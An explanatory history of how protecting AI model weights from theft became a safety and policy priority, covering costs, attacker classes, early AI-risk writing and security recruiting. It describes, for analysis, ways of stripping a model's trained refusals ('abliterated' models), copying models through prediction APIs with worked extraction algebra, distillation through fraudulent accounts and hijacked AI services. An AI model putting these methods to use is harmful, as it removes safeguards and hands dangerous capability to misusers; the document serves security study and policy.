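# How weight security became a priority in AI safety and policy

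## What model weights are and what a thief gains

Weight security is the protection of an AI model's weights against theft. Weights are numbers set during training that encode the model's abilities, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company that made it. Until about 2022, writing on the risks of advanced AI mentioned weight security mostly in passing. By the summer of 2023, leading AI companies were making promises about it to the White House, and governments, companies and lawmakers have argued about it since.

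### From training to a file

A developer starts with an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output. In a large language model, those calculations use billions of numbers called weights. These start out random, and training corrects them. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software measures the error, L. It then shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good. The security researchers Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav describe the result in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* as "really just a very, very long series of numbers".

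Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training.

Producing a model's weights is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study led by Nevo at the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The cost of the most expensive single training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026.

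The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%, respectively. Spending has grown a great deal since. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

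A thief skips nearly all of this. According to RAND, someone with stolen weights still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights themselves. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of ability so far) at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, GPT-4's $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. But the weights don't record the experiments that produced them, so a thief gets the finished model and only some of the knowledge needed to build the next one.

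### Copying the file

As an illustration, a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would take up 2 terabytes. At eight bits to a byte, that is 16 trillion bits. A link carrying 10 billion bits a second (10 gigabits) could move them in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, if the thief had the whole link and nobody interrupted. Storing each parameter in half a byte, a common way to shrink a model with some loss of quality, would cut the time to under seven minutes.

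RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender too, because terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a page of notes. If the company limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to 10 megabits a second, sending the same 2 terabytes would take eighteen and a half days, though the limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

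Nobody can reliably reverse the theft of model weights. Stolen weights keep working, unlike a stolen password, which a company can make useless by changing it. The company may not even know that a copy exists, because the original file remains in place, unaltered, as Nevo and Lahav pointed out to SecurityWeek. If the thief publishes the file, thousands of people may download it within days. If a state steals the file and keeps it secret, there are fewer copies to track down, but no outsider could verify a promise to delete them.

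In at least two cases, leaked weights have been published online. In 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had been giving to almost any researcher who asked. In early 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French AI company, anonymously uploaded a Mistral model under the name Miqu. RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo downplayed both leaks because neither company had guarded its model closely and Meta had planned to release LLaMA anyway. That seems right. The leaks are good evidence that weights can't be withdrawn once they are published, but poor evidence of how hard it is to steal them from a company that is trying to prevent it.

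### What weight theft is not

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without the developer's permission, whether the thief breaks in from outside or works for the developer. In public debate, people often confuse it with four other things.

One is the theft of algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had stolen this method before publication would have gained nothing to run that day, but would have had an advantage in each later generation of models. Methods are worth stealing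 because they save so much computing. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Methods are also much harder to guard than weights, because some fit into a few sentences and an engineer can give one away in conversation. But a method is of little use to someone without the chips, data and staff to apply it.

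Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Someone can do this without a break-in by asking the stronger model a great many questions and saving the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. Distillation produces only a partial copy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal. Anthropic is an interested party, though this statement limits the damage it could claim. RAND used looser vocabulary in 2024, when it included distillation in its list of 38 ways to get at a model's weights because it considered mimicry a form of copying.

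When a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights, anyone may download, run and alter them, so outsiders have exactly what a thief would have. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security professor Justin Cappos describes an open-weight model as one "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Unlike a theft, a release is the developer's choice, and the developer can test the model before deciding. RAND notes that once the weights are public, guarding any particular copy is pointless.

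People can misuse a model without touching its weights, for example by asking it for help with a cyberattack through the website or paid connection that customers use to reach it on the developer's machines. Criminals also hijack other people's access. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes attackers who look for unprotected AI services, use them to plan break-ins and leave the owner to pay for the computing. Newspapers may well call that stealing a model, but the attacker has no copy of the weights and loses access once the owner closes the service or cancels the key.

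### Three harms

The most direct harm is that the thief can run the model without safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for dangerous requests and ban the people who make them. Anthropic did so in 2026 after finding that users had put Claude to work "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported. A thief who runs stolen weights has no account for the company to ban. The model's trained refusals also offer little protection, because people can remove them. Peter Garraghan, who runs a company that tests AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, which somebody has altered so that it stops refusing. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under that word.

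The harm from a theft depends on what the model can do. In 2024, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that it was still unclear whether language models could be a "game changer" in biology. Nevo was more confident that some people would try to use models to cause harm. Within a month of GPT-4's launch, someone had used it to build ChaosGPT, an agent with the goal of destroying humanity, which made no progress. Hardware also limits who could run a stolen model. The 2-terabyte model in the example above would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which a criminal group or a small company could obtain but most individuals could not.

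Theft can also let a rival catch up. Nevo thought it might put an attacker years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Rodriguez objected that the next generation of models soon makes the stolen one obsolete. Nevo conceded that this matters for competition between countries, but replied that it matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one. The spending figures raise a second objection. If most of the cost of a frontier model is exploration, a follower who learns what worked can repeat it for a fraction of the price without stealing anything. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found it at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Theft is the fastest way to catch up and the only one that delivers the whole model, but a company with perfect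 weight security could still see its lead shrink.

The remaining harm is that theft could leave a developer less time for safety work. A developer that is well ahead can hold a model back for a few months while it tests it or works out how to control it. Waiting is much riskier if a rival has the same weights, because the rival may release the model or build on it first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support part of this argument. They warn that the spread of secret methods could wipe out a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build, and stolen weights could plausibly do the same for one generation of models. The claim that a lost lead would mean lost safety work is an inference. It assumes that the leader would have spent the time on safety and that the rival would be less careful. Writers on AI risk have relied heavily on this argument, and it is the hardest of the three to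 test.

### Who would steal weights

Three kinds of attacker recur in the debate: criminals, insiders and states. RAND divides attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and later matched a level of security to each. By its definitions, a serious criminal operation involves roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. A routine operation by a leading intelligence service involves about a hundred people and $10 million over a year, and the most capable states can run more than a hundred of these annually. For their few highest priorities, those states might commit a thousand people for years and up to $1 billion.

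Criminals mostly want money. Insiders have less skill and funding than a professional gang, but they start with access. An outsider may have bribed or threatened them, so an insider case can turn out to be a state's operation. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation to show how hard it is to rule out an insider leak. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. This isn't a forecast, because the 98% is made up and the calculation assumes each person decides independently, but it does explain why so many proposals begin by cutting the number of people who can read the full file.

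The abilities of state-backed attackers are the hardest to judge. In the well-documented SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, a group backed by Russian intelligence hid a back door in an update to widely used network software, and some 18,000 organisations installed it. The attackers then picked out more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went unnoticed for about 14 months. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about what would stop such an attacker. Some thought standard industry practice was enough, while others thought nothing physically possible would be. Nevo thinks past breaches clearly refute the first view and that the second is somewhat exaggerated, since states have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

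### Why weights, and why after 2022

Neural networks had used weights for decades before 2022, and files had always been easy to copy. Companies had commercial reasons to protect their models all along. When RAND announced its study in May 2024, Nevo said that AI security had until recently been "primarily a commercial concern".

Several things then changed close together, including spending and expectations. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, for all purposes, rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. When RAND's interim report came out, Nevo told VentureBeat that it seemed "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years. His claim was about models that did not yet exist, as much of the case for weight security has been.

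RAND gave two reasons for protecting weights. Weights combine the value of the chips, data and methods in a single object, and that object is comparatively easy to guard. A company can keep it on a few machines, and most staff can do their work without reading the whole file. By contrast, an engineer can remember an architecture, and much training data comes from the public web. The second reason is as much about convenience as danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some algorithmic secrets may be worth more than any single model, but companies and governments made promises about weights first. People outside a small circle did not care about weight security until after 2022.

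## Theft and secrecy in writing on AI risk before 2022

Before 2022, the few writers on AI risk who worried about theft were mostly thinking of source code and ideas. Many of them expected advanced AI to depend on a breakthrough, so they feared losing that insight more than losing model weights. Theft was also a side issue, except in a 2019 call for security specialists to work on AI. Leading companies published much of their research, so the main question was how much to withhold, and much of the later case for weight security developed from answers to that question.

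### Why a lead mattered

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would transform the world. Each team has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of precaution. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The three were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know more about each other. When teams have that knowledge, the risk is greatest if the leader is only slightly ahead, according to the summary in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021). Intuitively, a team that is far ahead can take more precautions without being overtaken than a team with a rival close behind.

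In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied this intuition to publishing. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, teams differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them will then be near the frontier when superintelligent AI comes within reach, and the leader's margin will be small, which takes away two options.

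A leading team that loses much of its lead may no longer be able to pause for safety work without falling behind. Developers may have to wait until the rest of an AI system exists before they can build part of its control mechanism. Bostrom supposed that designing, implementing and testing that part would take six months. For example, a team with a year's lead could do the work and still be six months ahead, while a team with a three-month lead would end up three months behind. When many teams are close to the frontier, at least one is likely to continue without adequate safeguards, and it is harder for all of them to agree to wait.

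In a close race, the leader also can't accept a safer system that performs worse, because doing so could mean losing. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could put up with the slow version until it found better control methods or persuaded other countries and companies to hold back.

Bostrom thought openness was probably good in the near term, and that ideas published long before the critical stage would have spread by then anyway. He suggested that outsiders might be especially useful for safety work, because it is easier to fool oneself about whether a system is safe than about what it can do. He also argued that openness would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. He called his conclusions tentative.

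A footnote in the same paper helps explain why ideas seemed to be the main target for theft. It models building an AI as finding k key ideas, each of which arrives at random at a rate of r per researcher-year. After y years, a lone researcher has found any given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all of them with probability p^k. For a group of n researchers, the rate is rn. If a lone researcher has an even chance of finding each of ten ideas, the chance of finding all ten is about one in a thousand, while a group of ten researchers would succeed about 99% of the time over the same period. If nine of the ideas are public, the lone researcher's chance rises to one in two. Bostrom considered the model too simple to be realistic and used it to compare large and small groups, but it also implies that stealing nine ideas would help the lone researcher as much as reading them in a journal.

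### From openness to theft

Bostrom does not discuss theft in his paper. He comes closest when he considers a government taking over a leading AI project and notes that open science would leave less to seize. The idea that theft amounts to involuntary openness is therefore an inference from his argument, but a small one, because stolen code brings a rival closer just as published code does, and the leader loses the same two options.

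The comparison isn't exact. A theft may create only one new competitor, while publication may create dozens. But a theft brings none of the benefits of openness, such as help from outside safety researchers, and it probably makes the rivals more hostile. An undetected theft also misleads the victim. A developer could start its six months of control work believing it was a year ahead when a rival already had its code.

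Stealing weights would also give a thief more than the openness Bostrom considered. He expected differences in computing power and data to preserve gaps between teams even if they all had the same code. A thief who takes the weights can skip the training that requires that computing power and data, at least for one generation of models.

### Yudkowsky's grades of security

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wrote about theft much more directly. In November 2017 he drafted a reply to an AI researcher who had asked what a good AI project would look like. MIRI published it only in May 2022. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, graded projects on operational security alongside their leadership, their willingness to keep research closed, their commitment to the common good,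 their understanding of the safety problem and their resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. His grades for security were:

| Grade | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Token | Random people can't wander through the building. |
| Improving | An amateur can't steal the project's secrets. The project encrypts material, and staff on closed work sign non-disclosure agreements. |
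| Adequate | A major government can't steal the secrets unnoticed without an unusual effort. All staff go through screening like that for a government security clearance. The AI runs in a guarded server room with no outside connection, instead of on Amazon's cloud. |
| Excellent | The project has military-grade or national-security-grade protection. |

"Adequate" is a demanding standard, but a government that made a special effort might still defeat security that meets it. RAND later made a similar distinction between a leading intelligence service's routine operations and its few highest priorities.

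Yudkowsky doubted that a project should try for "excellent" security. Any organisation able to provide it would also have power over the project, and he did not expect to find one he could trust with that power. He also thought that trying might do harm by changing how people thought about AI. Any proposal for the state to guard a private company's models raises the same problem of trusting the protector with power over the company.

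His strictness followed from how he expected AGI to arrive. He thought a project would have a working system for at least a year before it could safely use it to stop others from building a dangerous one. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. He thought a public leak would certainly end in disaster. A leak to several governments or groups of commercial spies very probably would too, partly because each government would fear the others. Even leaked ideas could let a rival build an unsafe system with a tenth of the labour. Someone who expects AI to develop more gradually, or to be easier to control, has much less reason to accept these conclusions.

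Yudkowsky wrote about "code" and "IP" (intellectual property) and never singled out weights, though he counted a running AGI as IP, which would presumably include its weights. He also worried about people at the top of the organisation. In a project with adequate leadership, the technical leaders could have a way ready to erase the disks if the board suddenly decided to publish the AI.

Hardly any of this was public in 2017. A strategy summary MIRI shared that year listed "strong opsec" (operational security) among the qualities of an adequate project, but left out the grades. When the full document came out, Rob Bensinger of MIRI commented that no existing AGI project was anywhere near adequate on all six dimensions. Another commenter pointed out that guarding the servers would not stop researchers from quitting and using what they had learned at a competitor.

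### From open publication to restricted access

In February 2017, researchers met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. The participants included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), is mostly about attacks that use AI, but it also mentions attackers who get hold of "algorithms and/or trained models". One of its proposals for further research was a chip that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off it unless they first deleted the original, which could limit the number of copies of a dangerous system. Brundage and colleagues knew of no secure processors developed specifically for AI.

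Elsewhere they argued that restricting the spread of AI code would never fully prevent misuse, because well-resourced attackers could get the code by spying. By 2024, RAND was treating much the same threat as a reason to protect model weights better.

Brundage and colleagues also asked whether developers should assess the risks of some research before publishing it and share sensitive results only with organisations that had good information security. They suggested "central access", in which customers use an AI service without receiving its technical details, as they already did with commercial image recognition. They wondered whether this could make AI widely available with less risk of misuse, but warned that companies might use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

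OpenAI was moving in this direction too. In April 2018, Clark testified to the US House of Representatives that OpenAI had recently published a charter (Clark, 2018). In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing. It also worried, much as Bostrom had, about a late race to AGI that left no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that got close to AGI first. The charter did not mention theft. Also in 2018, OpenAI cut a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities" from its mission statement, as the programmer Simon Willison has documented.

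The first prominent test came in February 2019 with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts that OpenAI built four versions and at first released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

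Solaiman and colleagues barely discussed theft. They considered state-sponsored groups, but as possible users of GPT-2 for disinformation. When they discussed sharing the model, they noted that more partners meant a greater chance of premature release through "hacks and leaks". OpenAI's arrangements with the four research institutions that studied GPT-2 looked more like weight security. OpenAI provided the model under a legal agreement, offered a secure interface that returned the model's outputs, or did both. The agreement barred partners from passing the model on, required an update every four weeks and made their liability unlimited.

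Withholding GPT-2's weights did not stop others from rebuilding the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated it but decided not to publish his version after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. GPT-2 is a weak precedent for spending heavily on weight security, since students could rebuild the model without stealing it. It is a stronger precedent for withholding weights for the public's sake. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delayed release as an attempt to allow time for testing and for society to adapt, and proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) calls for more study of the harm that reduced openness might do.

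A staged release also works only if the unreleased weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before it released the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). As with LLaMA, the company had planned to share them anyway, so it mainly lost control over the timing.

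### Copying a model through its answers

Under central access, the file stays on the company's machines, but the answers customers receive can reveal a great deal about the model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues had already shown this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) by copying models through the paid prediction services of Amazon and BigML. They trained the target models in their own accounts, so they didn't take anyone else's property.

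Their simplest attack uses only algebra to recover the parameters of a logistic regression, a small model that sorts inputs into classes. In the two-class case, the model takes a list of d numbers, x, and returns a confidence p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + β))). The attacker doesn't know the d weights in w or the constant β, so there are d + 1 unknowns. The formula can be rearranged to ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, so each answer gives one linear equation in those unknowns. With d + 1 random queries, the attacker can almost always solve for all of them.

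Tramèr and colleagues extracted a digit-recognition model from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. That many queries would have cost about 33 cents at the minimum price for Google's service, 50 cents per thousand. They also tested the obvious defence of returning only the predicted class, without the confidence score. Some attacks then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs for several types of model.

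Tramèr and colleagues worried that customers could avoid paying, that a copied model might reveal private training data, and that spammers who had copied a filter could learn to get past it. An AI race was not among their concerns. Brundage and colleagues drew on this kind of research when they suggested tools to detect attempts at remote extraction. Researchers were still studying such attacks in *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025). For a very small model, extraction can recover the actual weights, which makes it weight theft without a break-in. Distillation uses the same kind of remote access to large language models.

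### What nuclear spies suggested about AI

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying tends to reduce the leader's lead in a technology race. Its evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949.

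Historians disagree about how much time the stolen information saved the Soviet Union. David Holloway estimated that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Michael Gordin pointed out that Soviet scientists had to check the material so laboriously that they may have saved no time, though they gained certainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* is closer to Holloway's view, but argues that even certainty could have mattered. Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening.

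The American government also helped the Soviet project through what it published. Days after bombing Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that deliberately left out some details. Soviet engineers used the report as a guide, and spies supplied some of the missing details. Publishing part of a secret can make the rest more useful to a thief, which is a problem for a company that publishes its methods and guards only its weights.

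The study's main prediction for AI was that spying would matter less if the "scaling hypothesis" were true, meaning that existing techniques are enough to produce AI that transforms the world if developers make the networks large enough. Spies would then have no secret idea to steal comparable to the plutonium bomb design. But the study considered the theft of ideas, engineering knowledge and researchers' tacit skills, and did not list trained models among the things a spy might take. Once weights are included, the conclusion could easily reverse. If progress comes mostly from spending more on computing, much of the value ends up in the weights, which a thief can copy far more easily than a data centre.

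*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying on AI projects would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. Spying narrows the leader's advantage, tells rivals about each other's progress and makes them more hostile, all of which increase the danger in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe built a more complex model in which a close race is sometimes safer. A hostile team that is far behind may cut corners on safety because it has no other chance of winning, so theft that helps it catch up could reduce the risk. The paper acknowledges this possibility but concludes that the added hostility would outweigh the benefit, a judgement about the real world that cannot be settled with either model.

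Preventing espionage can also do harm. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice that an AI system is dangerous, and background checks may send talented people to less careful competitors. The United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

One reader of the study raised a more basic objection. A leader can slow down for safety only if it knows that it is ahead. If every project kept its secrets perfectly, each would have to assume that its rivals were at least as far along, and would spend as little on safety as it could. The reader also thought the models left out too much, since a country that believed it was losing might resort to sabotage or even war. The objection about secrecy is hard to reconcile with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more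 dangerous, and there is no record of AGI races to test either claim against. The argument that weight security makes the race safer is therefore weaker than it first appears, though the argument based on misuse doesn't depend on the race.

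## Recruiting security specialists into AI safety, 2018 to 2023

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on global catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI, began looking for a full-time expert in information security. By mid-2019 it still hadn't found one. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy but weren't writing on its behalf, described the search in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019) and suggested that people already worried about catastrophic risks should consider retraining in security.

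### A job that Open Philanthropy couldn't fill

The expert would have judged which security measures were feasible and how much they would deter attackers. Open Philanthropy also wanted this person to help its grantees adopt the measures and to build a field of security experts who cared about catastrophic risk. Senior professionals kept telling Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a "seller's market". Good candidates could earn six or seven figures running large teams, and a job with a grant-maker would do less for their careers. The job also didn't match any of the usual titles, which made it look risky to cautious applicants.

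Some of the difficulty was on Open Philanthropy's side. Its staff knew too little about security to judge candidates well. They were wary of hiring the wrong person, because whoever they hired would learn where the grantees' systems were weak. Grantees might also feel obliged to work with their funder's expert even if they had doubts.

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he had never seen such a "hiring nightmare". He had once asked a security professional to look out for candidates. The professional laughed and said that everyone asked that, and that the good people all had exciting, well-paid jobs where they barely had to work.

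One reader of the 2019 essay wondered why security specialists were so hard to hire. He or she had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no worse than other hiring, though someone who could secure Amazon cloud servers might cost $200 an hour or more. Open Philanthropy replied that it had tried a few consultants and they hadn't met its needs. It wanted someone who could think through attacks by states on unusual targets, design partly custom systems and train people to use them. Another reader pointed out that the form for interested security experts required a Google account, which would put off many people who cared about privacy.

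### Why theft would matter

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and other attackers to put increasing effort into stealing from leading AI projects. They worried that a malicious or careless group might steal AGI and be the first to deploy it. They also worried that theft could intensify a race between developers and leave too little time for testing and for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

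A footnote adds to Bostrom's argument about openness that even a developer with a comfortable lead will be more willing to spend time on safety checks if it is confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. In Bostrom's example, a team that expected a theft during its six months of control work would have a reason to hurry even before any theft occurred. Good security would therefore help partly by giving the leader justified confidence that its technology won't be stolen.

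Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that this view was common among people who had studied AI strategy for several years, though they disagreed about the details. The two thought someone who came to security from this background would pay more attention to state-backed attackers than a typical expert would, and could also argue for caution inside a leading AI project. They also saw uses for security experts in research. For example, cryptography might let rival projects prove to each other how they were using their computing power.

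They tentatively advised training in a top security team at a company such as Google, or perhaps at an intelligence agency. Anyone who then failed to find a job related to catastrophic risk would still have a lucrative profession. The essay had prompted at least one reader to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, which was due to start the following week.

### People, machines and suppliers

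In May 2022, the same month MIRI published Yudkowsky's grades of security, Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim wrote a follow-up to the 2019 essay. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and had commented on a draft of the essay. Heim worked at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They agreed with the essay's argument about theft and explained in much more detail why theft would be hard to prevent.

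Their example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 in a paper with 31 authors. Each developer of such a model needs some access to it, and an attacker could get in through any developer's laptop, perhaps with a malicious browser plug-in. The developers' code runs on rented cloud computers, which have their own flaws and which the developers may misconfigure. Other systems collect the training data, test the model and serve it to customers. All of them depend on software that outsiders wrote, including the core of the Linux operating system, which has more than 20 million lines of code. An attacker can also deceive people, for instance by persuading a help desk to reset someone's password.

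Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) gave the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure ones and used that access to reach the others. Ladish and Heim also warned that states might target AI chip makers, as well as researchers who advise on AI policy and may know what developers are planning.

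Some of these attacks don't require a state's resources. In early 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into the chip designer Nvidia by tricking people, and stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. Ladish thought calling the group teenagers was only a slight exaggeration.

Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's lead systems architect, discussed the Nvidia theft with 80,000 Hours in March 2022. She thought it was unfortunate but less damaging than it might seem, because chip designs are of limited use without the engineers and factories to make the chips. A thief can use stolen model weights without a factory, and DasSarma called weights "a very appealing target".

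Most of the protections she recommended were ordinary. A company can give its staff laptops it controls and check who they are each time they open something, instead of trusting everyone on the office network. If all the staff work in San Francisco and someone tries to open files from Omaha, the software should raise an alarm. The company can encrypt old versions of a model and move them to storage that takes hours to retrieve.

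Stricter measures make it much harder to get work done. The developers of some secret military software work in shielded rooms with armed guards outside, and can't bring in their own devices. They need copies inside the building of all the tools and documentation that other programmers download. DasSarma didn't think a company could run an online service entirely this way, though it could adopt some of the measures. She couldn't think of a case when asked whether anyone had ever stolen a machine-learning model. In the spring of 2022, the argument for weight security still relied on examples of theft from other industries.

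### Whether a company could stop a state

Several readers of the 2022 essay doubted that this effort would be enough. One thought that AI companies could become too difficult a target for most attackers, but that the most capable states would always find a way in, for example by recruiting an insider or compromising a supplier. Governments would then have to deter each other with treaties or threats. Ladish replied that an ordinary technology company couldn't stop such a state, but that one making an extraordinary effort might. He considered this an untested hypothesis well worth testing, because many plans for developing AI safely would fail if nobody could secure it.

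DasSarma said that if Anthropic produced AGI "in our kitchen" at the time, "it would be stolen". She was more hopeful about a future in which developers had years to prepare, because they could build systems around software mathematically proved to be free of certain flaws. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether companies should avoid training models that would be disastrous if they leaked. DasSarma agreed that the difficulty of securing such models was a reason not to train them. But she expected people to build them anyway, and thought that a company that could detect an attack in progress would have a better chance of containing the model for longer.

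In his own interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argued that security can be useful without being perfect. A state might still steal a well-protected model, but it could need months longer and run a greater risk of getting caught, and by then the developer might have a better model. Wiblin suggested that even if good security made a theft cost a billion dollars, that would be "peanuts" to China. Karnofsky replied that spies can fail at a difficult operation however much money they have.

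This is a good answer if the concern is a race, where a few months could matter a great deal, but it is weaker if the concern is misuse, because an outdated model can still do harm.

Ladish became more doubtful that companies could manage alone. By February 2024 he thought that stopping the most determined states would require heavy government involvement. He guessed, stressing that the figure was rough, that stopping them might take a third of an AI company's budget, which would put the company at a disadvantage against competitors that spent less. He also didn't want governments to take over completely, partly because hackers had got into American agencies too and partly because he feared what a government might do with sole control of AGI.

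Another reader of the 2022 essay thought the problem was mostly irrelevant, since very little of the research that makes AI more capable spreads through espionage. Plenty of evidence supported this at the time. AI companies published many of their methods, and outsiders had built their own versions of GPT-3 and of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. When someone else asked what was worth keeping secret, Ladish answered that companies were slowly becoming more careful about what they published and would probably go further as the potential for misuse became clearer. The sceptical reader conceded that nobody should leak a misaligned AI. The objection is also much weaker for weights than for ideas. OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-3 but kept the weights private, so a rival who wanted that exact model would have had to steal it.

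### Security becomes a recommended career

In 2022 Karnofsky described AI development as a race between cautious and incautious developers, and worried that the incautious ones could catch up by stealing. In February 2023 he turned this into career advice in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He thought it plausible that one more good person working on security would help as much as one more working on alignment. Security was also easier to enter, because newcomers could learn from a large existing profession.

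Later that month, Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *What AI companies can do today to help* that AI companies should invest more in security than their commercial interests required. Because systems secure enough for very dangerous models could easily take years to build, he suggested that companies hire some people for everyday security and others to experiment with more exotic arrangements that they might need later. He said more than one company had made a serious effort on each of his suggestions, but declined to name any. He disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI and owned equity in both.

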